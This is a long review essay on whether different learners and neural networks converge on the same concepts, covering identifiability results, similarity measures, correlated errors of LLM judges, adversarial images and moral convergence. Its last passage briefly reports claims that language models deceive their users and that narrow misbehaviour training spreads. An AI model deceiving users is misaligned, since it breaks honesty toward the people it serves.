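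This framework also allows noise between the concepts and the data, but only if all the models share the same noise process and it never makes two different distributions look alike. The two models of the on-off feature do not meet this condition. Squires and Ravikumar developed the framework partly because sparse autoencoders can extract very different features from the same data when only their random starting points differ.

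### What varied data can restore

Data from different classes or environments can break such ties. The covariance of the two mixed factors is

Cov(z₁′, z₂′) = (Var(z₁) − Var(z₂))/2

The covariance of the mixed factors is zero in the original pictures, where the ball's size and brightness both have a variance of 1. In a second collection, where the variance of size is 4 and that of brightness is still 1, the covariance is 1.5. A learner that requires its factors to be independent in both collections has to reject the mixture. But if the variance of brightness also rose to 4, the mixed factors would be independent again, and the second collection wouldn't rule out the mixture.

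In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove a much more general result for data divided into known classes. In their example, pictures of sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while pictures of turtles involve "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the two classes separates the concepts unique to sharks from those that apply to turtles, but it does not separate "predator" from "sleek body", since both are unique to sharks.

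Separating every concept requires what Zheng and colleagues call structural diversity. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class has that concept and the other classes together cover every other concept. Three classes can be enough for three concepts if each class lacks a different one. A common earlier approach needed 2n + 1 classes for n concepts, or seven classes for three concepts.

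With enough diversity, two learners that match the data in every class will have the same concepts, up to reordering and an invertible transformation of each concept. One learner's first concept may be the other's third, and one may measure size by diameter where the other uses volume, but neither will have a concept that mixes size with brightness. For properties that do not vary between classes, such as lighting, the theorem guarantees only that the learners can separate them as a group from the rest. Separating them from one another requires further assumptions about how they affect the pictures.

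Zheng and colleagues give dog breeds as a case where the theorem's condition fails. If every breed is furry and barks, and none has a distinguishing trait, comparing breeds cannot separate furriness from barking. Learners can still recover any concepts that do meet the condition. In experiments on pictures of clothes, the method found features corresponding to sleeve length and heel height, but in some other pictures several concepts remained mixed together.

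The theorem also assumes that the data are a smooth, reversible function of the concepts, and that the learner connects classes to concepts as sparingly as the true model does. Reversibility is a strong assumption because it means a single picture contains enough information to determine every concept. The theorem therefore does not cover a toxin that leaves no visible trace, however many classes of mushroom people photograph.

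Other kinds of variation leave more ambiguity. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, compare the probability of a set of concepts c in an environment a with its probability in a reference environment a₀:

log p(c|a) − log p(c|a₀)

Anything the two environments share cancels out, leaving only the effect of the change. If two models match the data in every observed environment, any translation between their concepts must preserve these differences. In the running example, the differences are linear functions of the concepts, so if the environments vary in enough independent directions, the translation must be a linear map plus a shift. That rules out nonlinear distortions, but one learner's "size" might still be a mixture of the other's size and brightness.

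According to Yi and colleagues, models that agree on the observed environments must also agree on new ones exactly when the translation preserves the differences in the new environments as well. Suppose the effects of two treatments add up on this logarithmic scale in every model under consideration. Two models that agree about patients who receive neither treatment and about patients who receive just one must then agree about patients who receive both. Without such an assumption, the models could match on all the existing data and still disagree about the combination.

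The table compares the assumptions behind these guarantees, taking Zheng and colleagues' theorem as the example of identifiability.

| | Natural latents | Condensation | Identifiability from varied classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What learners must share | Predictions about the same separate observations | Probabilities for the answers to the same questions | Predictions for each of the same known classes |
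| What the concepts must satisfy | Each observation reveals the concept, which explains all dependence between observations | No set of questions requires more information than its answers contain | Each data point reveals all the concepts, and classes differ in which concepts they involve |
| What learners then agree on | The concept, up to relabelling | Each concept taken together with those above it | Each concept that varies between classes, up to order and rescaling |
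| A case without a guarantee | Colour and illness as the two observations | Questions about both illness and labels | Dog breeds with no distinguishing traits |

These theorems concern idealised learners, and it takes measurements to find out how alike trained networks really are. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, bring the theory closer to language models by analysing what a model must represent if it predicts the next token perfectly. They assume that hidden concepts, such as tense or topic, generate the text. They also assume that the context almost settles the value of each concept, that the possible next tokens are varied enough, and that changing the next token has little effect on the probabilities of the concepts. The model's activations f(x) for a context x are then approximately

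f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁|x), log p(z₂|x), …] + b

where p(zᵢ|x) stands for the probabilities of the possible values of the i-th concept, A is a matrix that mixes the logarithms together, and b is a constant. Two models that meet these assumptions would contain information about the same concepts, each mixed in its own way.

Many combinations of concepts and mixing matrices produce the same activations, so the activations alone do not determine the concepts. Liu and colleagues therefore prefer solutions in which only a few concepts are active in any one context. They apply this preference to the probabilities instead of their logarithms, since a logarithm of zero means that the model assigns a probability of one to the concept being present. They warn that several sparse solutions may still fit equally well when there are more concepts than activations, and that some of these may capture only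 noise.

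## Do trained networks in fact come to represent the world alike?

Two networks rarely store the same thing in the same place. A layer may have 768 activations in one network and 4,096 in another, and the third activation in one has no special relation to the third in the other. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and check whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. Several methods turn this comparison into a score of representational similarity, and they have led to conflicting conclusions about the same networks.

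### Two measures on five animals

Suppose three networks each represent an animal by a single number. Real networks use hundreds or thousands, but one is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Network | Robin | Sparrow | Bat | Trout | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 11 |

To measure the overlap of nearest neighbours, we list each item's k nearest neighbours in both networks, find the share that appear on both lists, and average over the items. Suppose k is 1 and the items are five animals. In network A, the robin and the sparrow are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the trout and the salmon, and the bat's nearest neighbour is the sparrow. Network B has the same nearest neighbours, so its overlap with A is 1. In network C, the robin and the bat are each other's nearest neighbours, and the other three animals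 have the same neighbours as in A, so the overlap with A is 0.6. With n items, the average overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or 0.25 here.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the similarities between all pairs of items. We first subtract each activation's average over the items. The similarity K_ij of items i and j is then the sum of the products of their activations. If L_ij is the same quantity in the other network,

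CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

CKA is 1 when one table of similarities is a multiple of the other. For networks that use a single number, it equals the square of the ordinary correlation, which is 0.26 for A and B and 0.94 for A and C. The two measures therefore give different answers about which network is more like A. B keeps each item's nearest neighbour but moves the bat to the far end, while C keeps the general layout but rearranges the three flying animals.

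### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. According to Quanta Magazine, the work began in early 2023, when researchers knew that larger networks trained on more data did better at many tasks but did not know why.

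The researchers suggested three causes of convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, a larger network is more likely to find the best of them, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. They also proved a convergence result for idealised learners whose observations lose no information about the world.

Their first experiment compared 78 vision models. They tested each model on 19 classification tasks, then used 1,000 photographs of places to measure how many of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours any two models shared. Models that could solve more of the tasks represented the photographs more similarly to one another than weaker models did.

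The second experiment compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision models received the images, the language models received the captions, and the researchers treated each image and its caption as the same item. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. In a separate test, more detailed captions also increased the overlap.

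The highest overlap between language and vision models was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. This means that, on average, the two models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours, while chance would give about 0.1 of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences. They also tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend even among models of the same kind. They preferred to compare neighbours partly because it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

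### Correcting for chance and for the choice of layers

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić identified two ways in which larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. The first is width. Two networks with random, unrelated activations still have a CKA above zero, and it grows with the number of activations per item, whereas the chance level of neighbour overlap depends only on k and the number of items. The second is depth. Huh and colleagues had compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

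To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times and found the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected version of a score s is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

They applied this to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, on the same kind of Wikipedia data. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. However, the models did not agree on distances, even between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near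 each other, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

### A larger choice of neighbours

Neighbour overlap can make two models look more alike when few items are compared, a weakness that *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, April 2026) examines. Among only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the same in both models simply because there is only one other car. Among a million items, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model.

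When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set from 1,024 items to 15 million, the share of ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets. The overlap between vision and language models was also stable when the number of neighbours compared was always 1% of the items. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

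Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the items, a scale that Gröger and colleagues call local and Koepke and colleagues call coarse. This difference in terms makes their conclusions sound opposite, as if one paper described networks like A and B in the five-animal example and the other described networks like A and C.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend. Across 55 models, similarity to vision models levelled off when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but partly continued to rise on two tests closer to text prediction. Longer descriptions of images increased the similarity, but the gains stopped at 100–250 words, well below the similarity between two vision models. Short captions therefore could not explain the whole difference between language and vision models.

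### Structure or distance?

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA takes in distant items and depends on how far apart items are. In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences by using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. This measure covers the whole set of items but ignores the exact distances between them.

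For animals on a line, the tree links each animal to the next. Network A has the links robin–sparrow, sparrow–bat, bat–trout and trout–salmon. Network B has the first two and the last, but links the trout to the robin instead of to the bat. The two trees share three of four links, an overlap of 0.75.

You and colleagues used 204 pairs of vision and language models and the same correction for chance. Both tree overlap and neighbour overlap were above chance for every pair, and both generally rose with model size. They then gave less credit for a shared link when the two models disagreed about its length. For lengths a and b, each measured relative to the model's typical large distance, the credit was

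exp(−|ln a − ln b| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter (and has nothing to do with the threshold above). A 10% difference in length earns a credit of 0.91 when τ is 1, and 0.39 when τ is 0.1.

| Strictness (τ) | Share of neighbour overlap remaining | Share of tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter scores have to be lower, so the fall alone is not surprising. The increase with model size also flattened out, for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. You et al. concluded that models converge on which items are related, both nearby and across the whole set, but much less on the distances between them.

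### Did the correction remove a real effect?

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reanalysed all four studies and argued that their conclusions differ largely because they test for agreement of different strengths. Complete agreement on distances implies agreement on neighbours and trees, but not the other way round. The original hypothesis is that networks reach the strongest kind of agreement, but the main evidence for it concerns one of the weakest.

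They object to how Gröger and colleagues correct for choosing the best layers. The chance level of CKA is higher in layers whose activations vary in many independent directions. After shuffling, the highest-scoring layer therefore tends to be the one with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer that matched best on the real data. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. Subtracting each threshold from its score and dividing by one minus the threshold gives corrected scores of 0.25 and 0.17, which reverses the order of the models.

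Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and similarity to vision models, as measured by CKA. The correlation is 1 if similarity always rises with size and −1 if it always falls.

| Family | Best layers, uncorrected | Best layers, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
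| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the scores rose faster than the thresholds. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the language model, correcting for chance did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They therefore regard overall convergence as an open question.

That is a fair objection to the claim that overall convergence disappears, but it is weak evidence that such convergence exists. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and three models fall into any given order one time in six by chance. The results also depend more than they should on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues had capped extreme values. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend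 in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92.

They also reinterpreted the other two studies. The minimum spanning tree includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour, so tree overlap partly repeats neighbour overlap. All three links that networks A and B share are nearest-neighbour links. Among 136 pairs of real models, these typically made up about 88% of the shared links. The remaining links overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but the overlap showed no clear trend with model size, so the evidence for convergence across the whole set is weaker than You and colleagues suggest.

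Shi and colleagues used different data and reproduced the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. When they increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. They attribute at least part of this to scale, because with k fixed at ten, a larger set restricts the comparison to shorter distances. This seems compatible with Koepke and colleagues' reading, since a pair of models that agreed at short distances would have kept its overlap.

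### Shared attributes and shared predictions

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why networks might give items the same neighbours but different distances. It suggests that a network represents each item as a sum of a few attributes, each with its own direction in activation space. A bat might be the sum of "flies", "furry" and "nocturnal". Two items that share many attributes will be close in any good network, but how close can vary because networks give the attributes different strengths.

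To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from text, image and multimodal models, and measured neighbour overlap again using the sparse features. The overlap was usually higher than for the original activations, particularly between models of different kinds. They found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. The disagreement shrank roughly as one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how the error of an average shrinks as data accumulate. So some of the difference between networks may be noise from limited data. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters.

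Predicting what will happen next can also make networks more alike. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied systems that predict how a simulated environment changes after an action. The predictors all had the same design, but each received input from a different, fixed vision model. Over ten rounds of training, most predictors that used the transformer-based vision models DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE came to share more neighbours with a reference predictor, but one that used the older convolutional network ResNet did not. Further training did not steadily increase the similarity.

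Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small trained adapters to translate between them. With DINOv2 in front and SigLIP behind, the combined system reached its goal in 90% of trials in a simple maze and 62% in a harder task with a wall. The original DINOv2 and SigLIP systems both succeeded in 100% of maze trials, and in 90% and 86% of wall trials respectively. With MAE in front of SigLIP, the success rate was 72% in the maze and zero in the task with the wall. Similar neighbours therefore do not guarantee that one network can use what another has computed.

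### Networks and people

Networks could become more alike without becoming more like people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared vision models with people on an odd-one-out task, in which people see three images and pick the one that fits least well with the others. For a network, the odd one out is the image that remains after setting aside the two it represents as most similar.

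A network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, had a correlation of only 0.099 with how often it chose the same odd image as people, and so accounted for about 1% of the variation. But ImageNet accuracy was highly correlated with success when the odd image was the one from a different object category, so the networks were not simply bad at the task. People evidently also used similarities other than object category.

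Scale and architecture had almost no effect on agreement with people. Networks of different designs matched people about equally well if they had the same training objective, but changing the objective for a single design made a substantial difference. Models trained on larger and more varied datasets also matched people better than models trained on ImageNet alone. These results are compatible with Huh and colleagues' first experiment, since strong networks can agree with one another about similarities that people ignore, but they count against the idea that scale alone will give networks our concepts.

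Later results are more favourable for some concepts. Huh and colleagues found that two language models trained only on text arrange 20 colour words in roughly the way people perceive the colours. Statistics about which colours occur next to each other in photographs gave a similar arrangement. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey, describes a later experiment that directly trained a network to agree with people, using human odd-one-out choices to adjust its representations. This also improved the network's performance on several vision tasks.

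### What the scores leave unsaid about single concepts

A similarity score for whole representations can be high even if one network lacks an important concept. Suppose two networks each have 100 uncorrelated features of equal strength. If 99 are the same and the last is "contains the toxin" in one network and something unrelated in the other, their CKA is 0.99, even though only one of them has the feature that a detector of poisonous mushrooms needs.

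A low score can also be misleading. Suppose two networks both represent the size and brightness of a ball, which vary independently. One represents size ten times as strongly as brightness, and the other does the reverse. Their CKA is only 0.02, yet a linear probe could read both properties perfectly from either network. Bangachev and colleagues' explanation implies that real networks often differ in this way, though less extremely.

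The scores also do not determine what a shared feature represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of this kind cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If something in an animal's brain responds to both flies and small black pellets, it could represent flies and sometimes be mistaken, or it could represent "fly or pellet" and never be mistaken. Likewise, a feature that two networks share for all 1,000 mushrooms in the earlier example could represent either "red" or "red and toxic". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the further claim that they converge on reality. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint in terms of a probability distribution over events, and such a distribution is not itself a representation.

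Researchers can learn more about single concepts by breaking the comparison down. The 2022 odd-one-out study sorted its image triplets by the concept that separated the odd image from the other two. Networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects, a difference that an average over all triplets would hide. Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dravid and colleagues that found individual neurons responding to the same patterns in several vision models. Bangachev and colleagues paired the sparse features of different models one to one, choosing the pairing with the best overall match. The match was thousands of standard deviations better than for shuffled items, which rules out coincidence for the features as a group but does not show that any particular concept has a counterpart in the other model.

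## Does agreement between learners show that a concept is a good one?

Taking agreement between two networks as a sign that a concept is good assumes that the networks do not share their errors. A court trusts two witnesses more than one because two people who have never spoken to each other are unlikely to make the same mistake, but the second witness adds nothing if both got the story from the same newspaper.

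### What a second learner adds

Suppose two learners each answer yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy. If their errors are independent, both are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They agree on 68% of the questions, and when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). If they instead make exactly the same errors, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, which is no better than one learner alone.

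Most pairs lie somewhere between these cases. Let ρ be the correlation between the two learners' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Correlation adds 0.8 × 0.2 × ρ to the chance that both are right and the same amount to the chance that both are wrong, so

P(right | agree) = (0.64 + 0.16ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ)

| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
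|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 7% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 86% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The odds that one learner's answer is right are 4 to 1. Agreement from an independent learner raises them to 16 to 1, but agreement from a learner with an error correlation of 0.5 raises them only to 6 to 1. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely the learners are to agree on a right answer than on a wrong one. A thousand networks trained on the original mushroom labels would all learn "red" whether or not redness made anyone ill, so their agreement is no evidence about the toxin.

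How strongly agreement counts as evidence can also depend on which answer the learners agree on. The mushroom labellers are always right when they all say "poisonous", but right about only 500 mushrooms in 600 when they all say "not poisonous". *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses separate error correlations for good and bad cases to work out how many models in a committee should have to approve something before people accept it.

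Adding more learners helps when their errors are independent, just as extra labels corrected the labellers' random mistakes. A majority of eleven learners with 80% accuracy is right 99% of the time. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting. With correlated errors, the gain soon runs out. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of N learners who are right, when each has accuracy p, as

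p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

Suppose each of N learners acquires a concept with probability p, and any two learners have a positive correlation ρ in whether they acquire it. The share of learners that acquire the concept then has a variance of p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Independent learners would have a variance of p(1 − p)/N, so N correlated learners give only as much information about p as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, so if ρ is 0.5, a million learners give less information than two independent ones.

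*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate that remains however many models vote. It assumes that each model's mistakes depend partly on a factor shared by all the models and partly on chance. On some questions, the shared factor makes every model more likely to be wrong than right, so adding models makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If the models are 80% accurate and the shared factor accounts for half of the variation, the majority is still wrong about 12% of the time.

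### How often language models make the same mistakes

When two language models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

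*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always pick it.

Several studies from late 2026 convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent learners. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate unfamiliar quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models judge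 how pairs of sentences were related and found that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. They also compared the spread of the panel's answers with that of a large group of people. By that measure, the 32 models did about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task.

Using more capable models does not make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two chatbot answers was better. Ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When two judges with 92% accuracy agree, the chance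 that they are wrong is 0.8% if their errors are independent and 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

Errors were much less correlated between models of different ability, with a correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier model and a smaller one. Adding five smaller models to six frontier models raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Despite this greater independence, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the smaller models were much less accurate.

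### When the answer key is wrong

All these studies count an error whenever a model's answer differs from the reference answer, but the reference answer may itself be wrong. If two perfect models were scored against a key with mistakes in 8% of its answers, each would appear to be 92% accurate, and they would appear to make the same errors, with a correlation of 1. Some of the measured agreement among the best models could therefore come from correct answers that were marked wrong.

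Hossain and colleagues tested how much errors in the reference labels matter by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random. This raised the average correlation among their ten judges only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were wrong about more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference. The same number would matter much more for judges that are wrong 8% of the time. On a second dataset, GPT, Claude and Grok matched the reference labels only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The three models may have shared a mistake, or a better concept than the labellers had. The correlation would be the same either way, so someone would have to examine the disputed cases to find out.

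### Does the world or the learner supply the concept?

Similar doubts apply to concepts inside networks. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world itself supports compact summaries that are useful in many contexts, and that many kinds of learner will converge on them. Natural latents formalize this idea. If the hypothesis is correct, agreement between learners is a good sign, because the concept they share reflects something in the world.

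*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post from May 2026, accepts that learners converge but offers a weaker explanation. It suggests that concepts converge when learners face similar pressures in similar environments, and that the result may depend on features the learners happen to share. The post compares this to sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which have similar bodies because they all had to swim fast through water, although their ancestors were very different. That body shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one and look nothing like sharks.

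Some of those pressures are nearly universal. Computation always takes resources, so every learner benefits from compression. An exact physical description of an apple has about 10²⁵ variables, while treating it as one object with a position and a momentum takes only a few. The post's author expects aliens to discover arithmetic and geometry, and to have concepts such as "container" if they lived at roughly our scale. They would be likely to share our concepts of money or promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

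*An Ontology of Representations* makes a related objection to the Platonic representation hypothesis, arguing that current models converge on the statistics of a human-scale world that people have already filtered through their instruments and theories.

Both hypotheses predict that today's networks will share many concepts, so finding shared concepts does little to help us choose between them. The hypotheses make different predictions about learners with different designs or goals, and about what a hard search for cases that learners classify differently would find.

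### Pictures that separate networks from people

The post's main example is image classification. A trained classifier agrees with people about ordinary photographs, but somebody with access to the network can calculate a faint pattern that, when added to a picture of an apple, makes the network classify it as a toaster. People still see an apple. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reports that pictures that fool one network often also fool networks with other designs, but don't fool people to a comparable degree. The networks therefore agree with one another on a concept that differs from ours.

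Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to bring the two closer together. People see an object from many distances and angles, and their eyes constantly make small movements. The researchers imitated this by giving a network four versions of each picture at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with added noise and small shifts. They also found that a picture altered to fool the network's last layer usually left the middle layers unaffected, so when the network classified a dog as a car, a probe on those layers still classified it as a dog. They therefore combined predictions from many layers using CrossMax, a method that limits the influence of any one prediction.

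They tested the system on small photographs from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (10 categories) and CIFAR-100 (100 categories). An attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. At that strength, averaging the outputs of ten ordinary networks gave about 0% accuracy. Without any training on altered pictures, the best version of the new system was right about 72% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. A little such training raised these to about 78% and 51%. The alterations that did fool the system often made sense to people. For example, to turn a cloud into a mountain, an attack added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. The post concludes that human-like visual concepts are convergent, but only for networks that have to classify consistently across scales.

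Later tests weakened this result considerably. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the system from its published code and attacked it more thoroughly in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

| Pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89% | 64% |
| Altered by the original attacks | 62% | 48% |
| Altered by stronger attacks | 11% | 14% |

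Attacks of this kind repeatedly adjust a picture in whichever direction most increases the network's error. The system's random noise and CrossMax made that direction hard to calculate, so the original attacks missed many alterations that would have worked. Zhang and colleagues found them by attacking a copy that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then showing the altered pictures to the real system.

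The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report put the system's accuracy near zero, but a bug had allowed changes to the pictures up to 20 times larger than the limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) described the bug, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version of the report. Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model. He also showed a lecture audience two altered pictures and a short list of categories. Most of the audience made the same mistakes as the model, taking the house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Two pictures are too few to show that people and the model generally make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the alterations in their own tests made sense to people.

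The stronger attacks support the post's warning but undermine its example of a remedy. They showed that classifiers that had seemed to share our concepts differ from us. It is also unclear how much the multiple resolutions contributed, since without the combination of layers they gave 41% and 25% even under the original attacks.

### Replies to the convergent abstraction hypothesis

Several readers doubted that the two hypotheses are different. One replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are nearly universal, so any concept they alone produce would be as natural as anyone could ask. Another reader, quoted in a later copy of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, drew a comparison with wings, which evolved several times because the laws of physics limit how an animal can fly. On this view, convergence and the structure of the world would be two aspects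 of the same phenomenon. This seems right for concepts such as "solid object", but less convincing for those that depend on a particular kind of eye or on a large body of human writing, which are the post's main concern.

One reader also argued that natural concepts need a natural way to measure similarity, and that there may be none. Colours that form a tight cluster when described by red, green and blue components can be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. A defender of natural abstractions answered that information theory does not depend on such choices. If dots come from two sources and we warp the picture until no clusters are visible, the shortest description of the dots still refers to two sources. That answers the point about colour scales, since a reversible change of scale does not alter how much information one variable carries about another. But the natural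 latent still depends on how the data are divided into variables. It was "red" when the variables were two people's labels, and the toxin when they were two people's illnesses.

Another reader proposed an experiment in which one learner trains on a second learner's answers. Many rules fit any finite set of answers, so if the two learners still agree on new inputs, they presumably tend to learn the same rules. The experiment would measure how similarly the two generalise, but two networks might agree only because they have the same design. To test whether the concept comes from the world rather than from a shared design, researchers would need learners that differ as much as possible.

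### The same representation with different content

Even a perfect match between two networks might not mean that they share a concept. In July 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML* drew on teleosemantic theories, in which what an internal state represents depends on what it is for and how the rest of the system uses it, not just on what triggers it.

Suppose two networks have an identical internal state that is active for all red mushrooms. One network passes this state to a component that throws away dangerous food, and the other passes it to a component that sorts photographs by colour. Any score of how similar the two states are would be perfect. But when the state is active for a harmless red mushroom, it is wrong in the first network and right in the second, so it represents danger in the first and colour in the second.

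Early versions of these theories derived function from evolution, which would leave neural networks without any content. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows function to come from learning and feedback instead. Networks can then have content, but it may depend on the people who labelled their training data. If a network's only feedback was whether it matched their labels, then the function of its "poisonous" state is arguably to indicate what the labellers would call poisonous, even if many other networks have the same state. The paper recommends studying what a representation does in particular tasks, which similarity scores don't measure.

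### Would different learners converge on "good"?

The dispute matters most for moral concepts. *Moral realism*, a forum post, defines a "convergent morality thesis", which holds that a substantial share of possible minds would want roughly the same things if they knew more and reflected further, and that we would also come to regard those things as good. The second condition is necessary because other minds could agree perfectly on something we would reject. The post suggests reasons to expect convergence even if there are no objective moral facts.

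In *Dialogue*, a written debate from 2026, the AI researchers davidad and Alfour disagree about whether language models have already found such a concept. davidad thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models went beyond imitating human values and grasped what it means to be good. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them until they fit together. He also cites experiments in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. He infers that good behaviour can spread in the same way, which would make sense if models had a general concept of good. He accepts that models still deceive their users, which he attributes to reinforcement learning on coding tasks and to hostile instructions from developers. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism,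 and the most important actions*, he also predicts that some models would more likely than not remain beneficial as they reflected and improved.

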